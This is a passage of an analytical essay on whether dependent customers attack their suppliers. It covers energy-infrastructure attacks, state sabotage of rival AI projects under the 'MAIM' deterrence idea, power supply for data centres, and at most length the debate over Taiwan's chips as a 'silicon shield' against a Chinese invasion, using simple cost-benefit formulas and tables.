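| Target | Likely attacker | Relation to the supplier | Effect on customers |
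|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq, 2019 | Iran, which denies it | Enemy and rival producer | Higher prices for about two weeks |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | Ukraine, according to German prosecutors; Ukraine denies it | Enemy | No immediate loss, but no way to resume |
| Druzhba, August 2025 | Ukraine | Enemy and transit state | Deliveries stopped for about two weeks |
| Gulf energy sites, 2026 | Iran and its allies | Enemies of the suppliers and their protector | Years of reduced gas supply, and a bypass pipeline at half capacity |
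| Gulf data centres, 2026 | Iran | Enemy of the owner's home country | Outages, then a move to other regions |

None of these attackers was a customer trying to secure its supply. The cases are all famous and mostly come from two wars, so we can't use them to estimate how rare such customers are.

### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

A state might also attack a data centre to stop what a rival is building there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts such attacks if a country tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

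Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the country succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it could dominate every other state and perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone, so a rival fears for its survival either way. They also think that large AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. A government that bids for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, which may deter it from trying.

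They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim it already exists between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses. They also want inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

A rough formula, which is not theirs, shows what drives the saboteur. Let q be the chance that the rival's project ends in domination or disaster, L the loss if it does, d the chance that sabotage prevents this, and K the cost of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

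dqL > K

With q = 0.4, L = 100, d = 0.5 and K = 15, the attacker gains 20 from sabotage and loses 15. This calculation does not use V, the value of a secure supply in the earlier threshold formula. The expected attacker is therefore one that fears being dominated, whether or not it buys anything from its target.

If the saboteur did buy AI services from the same data centres, it would lose them too. If these services are worth 10 to the saboteur, its loss from sabotage rises to 25, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Dependence makes an attack less likely in this case, so a government that bars its rival from its AI services removes one of the rival's reasons not to attack.

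Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for attacks on data centres. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and it did not depend on either target for anything. A 2010 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider doing so, when they felt highly threatened by the country building it. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but never did, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on American or Chinese data centres today would hit a country that has them.

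Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the nuclear analogy in 2025. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, based on a forecast of what a rival's AI will be able to do. Leaders may hesitate to risk a war over a forecast, and their rivals may count on that hesitation.

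The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments may be unable to see how close a rival is. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects and two of them are dangerous. Even if intelligence agencies spot both and wrongly suspect only 5% of the others, about five of the seven suspected projects will be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a project follows the rules, without revealing its secrets. This would help, but a government has to accept inspectors before a crisis, and a country that believes it is winning has little reason to let them in.

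Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer sabotage that does little diplomatic damage, which favours hidden action over open attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary technical failure will not be deterred by it. They reply that each side's general readiness to act must be common knowledge, even if particular acts stay hidden. That could work between governments that take each other's threats seriously. More fundamentally, fear of sabotage may lead a country to hurry or hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would only postpone superintelligence, and they hope states would use the time to agree on verification.

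No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's leading AI project, although American and Chinese companies openly say they want to build superintelligence. Any sabotage may have been secret, or governments may not yet believe that these projects threaten their survival. Either way, there is little public evidence that MAIM already restrains anyone. The argument is more convincing about who might attack an AI data centre, namely a state that fears what the project could produce, as in the attacks on nuclear reactors.

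### Electricity for data centres

Customers very rarely attack power companies, even though almost everyone depends on them. A data centre, for example, needs electricity constantly and can store enough for only a short time. This suggests that dependence does not lead customers to attack their suppliers.

The closest case to an exception is Gaza, which bought much of its electricity from Israel. In July 2014 a rocket from Gaza hit a power line in Israel that supplied the territory, and about 70,000 people there lost power. Gaza's dependence on Israeli electricity neither caused the attack nor prevented it. The attackers were at war with Israel for other reasons and probably did not mean to damage their own side's supply.

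States that feared an electricity cut-off have usually built other connections. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania relied for decades on a grid that Russia controlled. They spent years building links to the rest of Europe and left the Russian grid in February 2025 without a blackout.

No firm is publicly known to have sabotaged its own power supplier. Some have stolen electricity from theirs, which they can do only while the grid is working. Malaysia's national power company says that illegal cryptocurrency miners have taken more than $1 billion worth of electricity since 2020.

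Deliberate attacks on a customer's power supply come from the customer's enemies. In March 2024 left-wing extremists in Germany set fire to a pylon near Berlin, which stopped production at Tesla's car factory for about a week. Their target was Tesla rather than the grid company. As data centres become more unpopular, opponents of this kind are a greater threat to their owners than data centres are to power companies.

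Power has become scarce for AI firms because they can build a data centre faster than a utility can build power stations and lines. These firms can afford to pay more for it. A data centre that used one gigawatt all year, at $60 per megawatt-hour, would spend about $530 million on electricity. If it held $30 billion worth of chips that last five years, each idle year would waste $6 billion. The owner would lose less by paying three times the normal price for power, an extra $1.1 billion, than by leaving the chips unused.

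Owners have therefore responded much as resource dependence theory predicts:

- **Long contracts.** In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner is restarting for the purpose.
- **Their own generation.** Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis because it did not want to wait for the grid, and residents objected to the pollution.
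- **Buying a supplier.** In December 2025 Google's parent company agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres.
- **Using less at peak times.** Google has agreed with two American utilities to reduce some of its AI work when demand on the grid is high.

Data centres are in sharper conflict with other electricity customers. A new data centre can raise prices for households on the same grid, and governments have begun to decide who goes without power. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin, and a Texas law of 2025 lets the state's grid operator disconnect large new users in an emergency. Because the Texas law sets out the cut-off in advance, companies can prepare for it with backup generators or build elsewhere. They have lobbied over the terms, and many still want to build in Texas.

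## Chips and the risk of an attack on Taiwan

Almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. China also buys Taiwanese chips and competes over AI with the other major buyer, the United States. An attack could therefore have several motives at once, and writers disagree about whether China's need for the chips makes an attack more likely, makes it less likely or has no effect.

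### Who relies on Taiwan

Taiwan's share of the market depends on which chips one counts. Courtney Donovan Smith, a columnist for Taiwan News, distinguishes three figures that other writers often confuse: in 2022 the island made about a fifth of all chips, over half of those made under contract for other firms, and more than 90% of the most advanced ones. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, from April 2026, also puts the share of the most advanced chips above 90%, and says no other manufacturer could supply Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom with advanced chips on the scale they need. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of production. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, cites a 2022 industry report which estimated that American output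 would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming.

China's reliance on Taiwan's chips is harder to measure. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, reports that China bought 61.2% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2020 and 53.8% in 2023, but this measures how much Taiwan needs China as a buyer. *Taiwan cautions Beijing over semiconductor exports* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 2022) puts Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at 36%, while the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* puts it at up to 60%. The higher figure is suspiciously close to the export share and may be that share mistaken for the import share. China also re-exports many of these chips inside phones and computers.

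The United States has restricted China's access to the best chips since October 2022 but has recently loosened the rules. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports that Washington lifted limits on chip-design software in July 2025, and in January 2026 began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, case by case. By June it had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. China still can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Because Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, each sale Washington approves slightly increases China's reliance on the island.

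New capacity elsewhere will take years to change this. Under a trade deal of January 2026, Taiwan promised $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies expand in the United States, where TSMC has pledged to invest $165 billion. The US government wants to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. These figures come from a CNBC report that MEXC reposted in Indonesian as *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. TSMC's Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips and should reach 2 nanometres, which allows more densely packed transistors, by 2030. TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

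The gap is partly deliberate. A Taiwanese official told parliament in December 2025 that companies may export only technology two generations behind the best, according to the broadcaster TVBS. Jacobs reports that by 2030 current projects should raise American capacity by about half, but only to around 10% of world output.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison wrote in 2000 that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) explains the original idea by comparing Taiwan with Kuwait, whose oil was so important that the United States would fight to protect it. This argument concerns a powerful protector, like the one in the model of Battiston and colleagues. Later versions add that China needs the chips too and would lose them in a war, and only this addition concerns the dependent state's own restraint.

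Taiwanese officials have encouraged both beliefs. Wang Mei-hua, then economy minister, warned Beijing in 2022 that a conflict would disrupt chip supplies. In 2025 Francois Wu, the deputy foreign minister, said Taiwan would keep the most advanced production at home and remain "indispensable", according to TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil*. Donald Trump said in 2024 that China would hesitate to bombard the island because it did not want to lose the chip plants. Taiwan also hopes swarms of drones will help protect it, according to *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026).

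China's failure to invade so far is weak evidence that Taiwan's chips deter it. China did not invade between 1950 and 1990 either, when those chips mattered little. The American navy could have stopped an invasion fleet for most of that time, which is enough to explain why China did not invade. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) think that this protection has weakened and that China could now probably overrun the island even if the United States intervened. If they are right, the deterrent effect of the chips is only now being tested.

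Smith objects that losing Taiwan's chips would add little to the harm China would suffer in a war. China would face sanctions, and the US Navy would almost certainly block much of the fuel, food and industrial inputs it imports, so its economy would be devastated even if the fabs (chip factories) kept running. The best reply is that the loss of the fabs would last longer. Sanctions can end with a peace agreement, and tankers can sail again within days, but replacing Taiwan's chip industry would take years.

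Contrary to the usual account, Pham and Scholten argue that China is deterred less by TSMC than by the foreign suppliers TSMC can't work without. They write that China would have more reason to invade if Taiwan could make advanced chips from its own inputs alone. In a separate statistical study, they found that trade still deters conflict, but that its effect depends on whether the goods pass through chokepoints with no substitute. Their article gives no estimate of how large the effect is or how much of it applies to Taiwan.

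### What China would gain by seizing the fabs

Some writers fear that China's need for chips will tempt it to seize Taiwan's chip factories. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who was not speaking for the government, said that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that the United States could fall two generations behind if China absorbed Taiwan. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, quotes both Chen and Work but calls the captured industry a "hollow prize".

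TSMC depends on foreign suppliers to make its chips. Its customers design the chips with software that comes mostly from American companies. TSMC then prints the designs onto silicon wafers with ASML's machines, which need German light sources and optics. American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA add thin layers of material and check for tiny defects. The light-sensitive chemicals come largely from Japan. The machines also need spare parts, software and regular service. If the suppliers' governments banned sales and support, the fabs could run on their stocks at first, but they would lose output as parts wore out and chemicals ran short.

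An occupier would also need TSMC's engineers, who might leave, refuse to work or work badly. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, point out that forcing people to do a difficult job well is much harder than forcing them to stop doing something. The occupier would need customers' designs too, and Nvidia and Apple could hardly keep sending theirs. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but TSMC's dependence on its supply chain supports his claim.

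Suppose, then, that only a tenth of the fabs' output survives capture. With s at 0.1 and the other values unchanged, the earlier threshold formula gives

ps − C/V = 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.23

With these numbers, seizing the fabs for their output is never worthwhile, even if a cut-off is certain, because the chance of continued trade would have to be below zero. Seizure could be worthwhile only if more than 43% of the output survived. Even a customer that placed unlimited value on the chips would attack only if it put the chance of continued trade below 7%.

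McKinney objects that this takes too short a view. China's engineers have already surprised outsiders by making 7-nanometre chips with an older generation of machines, and given enough time they might get the captured equipment working well enough to raise s. However, unlike the oil from a reopened well, the chips from a fab that reopens after five years would be outdated.

A better objection, from Collins and Erickson, is that foreign suppliers might choose to keep the fabs running. In their scenario, China never invades. It holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan for months, lets chip shipments through and offers to end the pressure if a Chinese group can buy 51% of TSMC. By then the company's value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion, so the stake costs $153 billion instead of $357 billion. The United States and its allies need the chips so badly that they may be unwilling to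 stop supplying a TSMC under Chinese control. If such pressure works half the time, preserves 80% of output and brings losses of only 10, the threshold is (0.5 × 0.8) − 0.10 = 0.30, so coercion would be worthwhile for a customer that expected trade to end.

Collins and Erickson consider this outcome unlikely. Taiwan blocked Chinese bids for three chip-packaging firms in 2015, and they suggest giving Taiwan's government a veto over any sale of TSMC. Even after a takeover, TSMC's staff could refuse to cooperate, and the split at Nexperia shows that even a takeover through the courts can break a chip company's supply chain. But if China did want TSMC's output, it would have much more reason to try coercion than to invade.

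### Chips beside Beijing's political aims

David Sacks, a Taiwan specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser of the same name), thinks chips explain very little of the risk of an attack. In CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, he argues that China's wish to rule Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agricultural. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack, regardless of the economic damage. Smith adds that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has repeatedly put other goals above growth, for example by shutting down whole cities to contain Covid.

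This is good evidence about why China wants Taiwan, but weaker evidence about why it has waited. McKinney argues that Beijing has had the same political motive for 75 years, so its restraint must come from what it would lose by acting, and the chip industry now affects how much that is. Chinese leaders have weighed Taiwan against other interests before. In 1975, Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that China did not want the island yet and might take it back in a hundred years.

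The two views can be compared by adding a political prize, T, to the threshold formula. T is the value to Beijing of ruling Taiwan, on the scale where a secure supply of chips is worth 100. China receives it only if the conquest succeeds, so attacking is better than waiting if

pT + psV − C > rV

The table shows how large T must be, with p = 0.7, V = 100 and C = 30 as before.

| Share of output that survives (s) | T needed if trade is 60% likely to continue | T needed if trade is 10% likely to continue |
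|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 49 | None, since the chips alone justify attack |
| 0.1 | 119 | 47 |
| 0 | 129 | 57 |

If T is 1,000, as Sacks's argument implies, every entry in the table is irrelevant, and only military costs far above 30 can explain China's restraint. If T is close to 100, chips could determine whether China attacks. Nobody outside Beijing's leadership knows which value is closer, and T may change with events in Taiwan. The formula also leaves out the possibility of peaceful unification later, which gives China another reason to wait.

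In CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, Sacks accepts that chips discourage war by increasing the losses it would cause. He and McKinney therefore disagree about how close China is to the point where somewhat greater losses would change its decision.

### Export controls and the cost of war

A country that has already lost access to a supplier's best products has less to lose from attacking it. McKinney and Pham and Scholten both apply this reasoning to American export controls. The more chips China has to do without in peacetime, the smaller the shock if war cuts off the rest. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which further reduces its need for Taiwanese chips.

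The controls would weaken deterrence, though much less than a complete embargo, because they cover only the most advanced chips, and China still buys more than half of Taiwan's chip exports. In the table, cutting the chance of continued trade from 60% to 10% lowers the necessary T from 119 to 47 when s is 0.1. If the restricted chips made up a fifth of the value of China's supply, the necessary T would fall only to about 104.

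It is also unclear how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency the controls caused. China launched its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, before the main American restrictions. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States was willing to let them buy. Beijing apparently wants to depend less on foreign chips even when it can get them, so lifting the controls might not restore much of the lost deterrence.

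The effect may also differ between chips and the tools for making them. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, raises the option of restricting tools and design software more broadly so that China keeps relying on imported chips, though he acknowledges that this could be costly for the United States. A ban on chips leaves China with less to lose in a war, while a ban on tools keeps it dependent on imports, at least until Chinese firms learn to make the tools. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that a working Chinese EUV machine is unlikely before 2030.

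McKinney adds that the controls are dangerous even if China fails to replace the chips, because force might then look like the only way to catch up in computing. This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes China expects to run the captured fabs, which the same controls would make harder by cutting off equipment and service.

American policy could also weaken the shield, because the United States may be less willing to defend Taiwan if it makes enough chips at home. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022), which supports the shield, concedes that moving production abroad could quite possibly give China a short-term reason to invade. Defense Priorities sees the opposite danger, that the United States might go to war over the chips. It argues that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would, so the fabs are no reason to fight.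 Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) gives a similar warning.

### Denying chips to a rival

China would not need working fabs if it wanted to stop the United States from getting Taiwan's chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that fear of an American lead in AI could give Beijing this motive. The United States relies on Taiwanese chips for its lead, while US export controls restrict China's access to them and so limit what China would lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the opportunity to shrink as the plants in Arizona become more independent of Taiwan, which they think is unlikely before 2030. A shrinking opportunity would give China a reason to act early, much as dwindling oil supplies gave Japan one in 1941.

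Let A be the value to China of the damage to its rival, and d the chance that an attack stops production. China gives up its own expected supply, rV, and pays C, so an attack for this purpose alone pays if

dA > C + rV

Stopping a fab is easier than capturing it intact, so d can be higher than p, and s doesn't matter. With d at 0.9 and A at 80, denial is worth 72 to the attacker. If trade is 60% likely to continue, the attacker's expected loss is 30 + 60 = 90, so it does better not to attack. If trade is only 10% likely to continue, the expected loss falls to 40, and attacking is the better choice. Export controls therefore matter more for denial than for seizure, where a low s already rules out an attack.

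The example keeps C at 30 only for comparison. C would be much higher in a war that drew in the United States, and at 100 denial is not worthwhile for China in either case. Denial would also work slowly, because American companies would keep the chips already in their data centres. Pham and Scholten cite figures that give the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%. China can also hurt American industry with less harm to itself, for example through its export controls on rare earths.

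Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing, and they do not claim that China plans such an attack. They note that Chinese leaders may regard American talk of superhuman AI as hype. But they warn that a government already considering an invasion for political reasons might count the damage to American AI as a further benefit. The same motive could lead a state to sabotage a rival's AI project, though in this case the factories belong to a third party.

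### The proposal to destroy the fabs

In their 2021 article "Broken Nest", Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They thought the United States could no longer rely on the threat of a major war to deter China, because China might doubt the threat and might win the war. They argued that Taiwan should instead make sure that conquest would leave China worse off.

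Their plan also called for the United States to offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and prepare sanctions on chip sales to China, and for Taiwan to arm itself for a long resistance. Washington would also reassure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing could tolerate waiting. McKinney and Harris did not expect any one of these threats to be enough. They thought credibility was the main difficulty, since Taiwan would have to ruin its own economy after a defeat, and suggested that an automatic mechanism could help.

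They cite Sweden as a precedent, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also kept selling it ore for most of the war, which gave Germany little reason to invade. The case therefore can't show whether the threat deterred Germany.

Taiwan's government rejected the idea. In October 2022 the head of its National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, said that destroying the fabs was unnecessary because they could not operate without foreign parts and machines, even if China owned TSMC, according to Taiwan News. In May 2023 an American congressman, Seth Moulton, suggested telling China that the United States would blow up TSMC if it invaded Taiwan. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported.

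Others objected that the threat would harm Taiwan's defence. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles and that an embargo on chip sales to China would work better. Sacks calls the proposal a gift to Chinese propagandists, who have used it to persuade the Taiwanese that Washington sees them as pawns. McKinney replies that the propagandists left out the condition that China invade first, and that he and Harris wanted Taiwan's leaders to make the decision.

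In the table above, when trade is 60% likely to continue, a credible threat of destruction raises the necessary T from 49 to 129 if China expects 80% of the output to survive, but only from 119 to 129 if it already expects 10% to survive. Chen and Sacks are therefore right that the threat adds little if Beijing believes the fabs would be useless. McKinney's case depends on Beijing being more optimistic about the fabs than Chen and Sacks are, and Chen Wenling's remark suggests that at least some influential people in China have been.

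A less destructive option has since emerged. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely. McKinney welcomes this option because a third party's involvement makes the threat more credible and because it lowers the risk of accidental destruction. Taiwan would also not have to blow up its own industry.

The United States relies on Taiwan's fabs more than almost anyone, yet Moulton and Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, both spoke openly of destroying them. They wanted to do so only after a Chinese invasion, when the United States would expect to lose the supply anyway and so would give up little. Neither man had the authority to order it, and no American government has publicly adopted the idea.

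### Wargames, surveys and forecasts

The best-known wargames test whether an invasion would succeed and provide little evidence about what would cause one. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published the results of 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion in 2026. China failed to take Taiwan in most runs, though all sides suffered heavy losses. Each run began after Beijing had decided to invade, so the game could not show whether chips affected that decision. A 2025 CSIS study of 26 blockade games had the same limitation, because China had already chosen to impose the blockade.

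*When the Chips Are Down*, which the Center for a New American Security published in 2022, comes closer because the players in its game competed over Taiwan's chip industry. Defense Priorities cites it as an example of the view that the shield could endanger Taiwan as well as protect it. But the game had no second version in which chips did not matter, so it can't show how much they changed the players' choices. Players who know a game is about chips are also likely to focus heavily on them.

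Expert surveys also don't isolate the effect of chips. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, 52 American and 35 Taiwanese specialists judged which kinds of pressure China could use against Taiwan and how it might act. Their answers combine political, military and economic reasons. ISDP mentions polls in which the Taiwanese public believes in the silicon shield, but these are not evidence of what deters Beijing. The American intelligence agencies' latest public assessment, quoted in The Straits Times, is that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable. It doesn't separately estimate the effect of chips.

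None of these studies isolates the role of chips. An experiment could do so by giving many groups of players the same crisis and telling half of the groups that the most advanced fabs had already moved out of Taiwan. With only 20 groups per version, a difference of 10 attacks to 6 could easily be due to chance. The players would also have to think like China's leaders, which no experiment can guarantee.

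### Four dependent actors compared

China is the only main customer that threatens to take Taiwan by force, but the United States needs the advanced chips more. The United States has so far pressured Taiwan through trade. It threatened tariffs to persuade Taiwanese chipmakers to build in America, and its commerce secretary proposed that the two countries split chip production equally, which Taiwan refused. TSMC's investments in Arizona give the United States some of what a country might hope to gain by seizing Taiwan's chip industry, while the suppliers and engineers still cooperate.

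In the table, Germany represents a dependent middle power, and "usable gain" means what the actor could expect to get from the fabs by force.

| Actor | Need for Taiwan's chips | Expected cut-off | Alternatives | Reach | Usable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | High | Partial already, through American controls | Growing, but behind at the leading edge | Yes, at great risk | Very low from output, possibly higher from denial |
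| United States | Very high | Low, except in a war over Taiwan | Arizona plants, limited until about 2030 | Yes, but against a partner it protects | Very low, and less than trade provides |
| Germany | High for cars and industry | Low, except in a war over Taiwan | A TSMC plant in Dresden and other makers of simpler chips | None in Taiwan | None |
| Large AI firm | Very high | Low, except in a war or if other buyers outbid it | Several chip designers, but most use TSMC | None | None |

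Published evidence supports the entries on alternatives, American and Chinese need, and China's partial cut-off. The ratings of German need, reach and usable gain are judgements, and so are the other three estimates of an expected cut-off. China's possible gain from denial is the least certain entry, because it depends on how much Beijing fears American AI.
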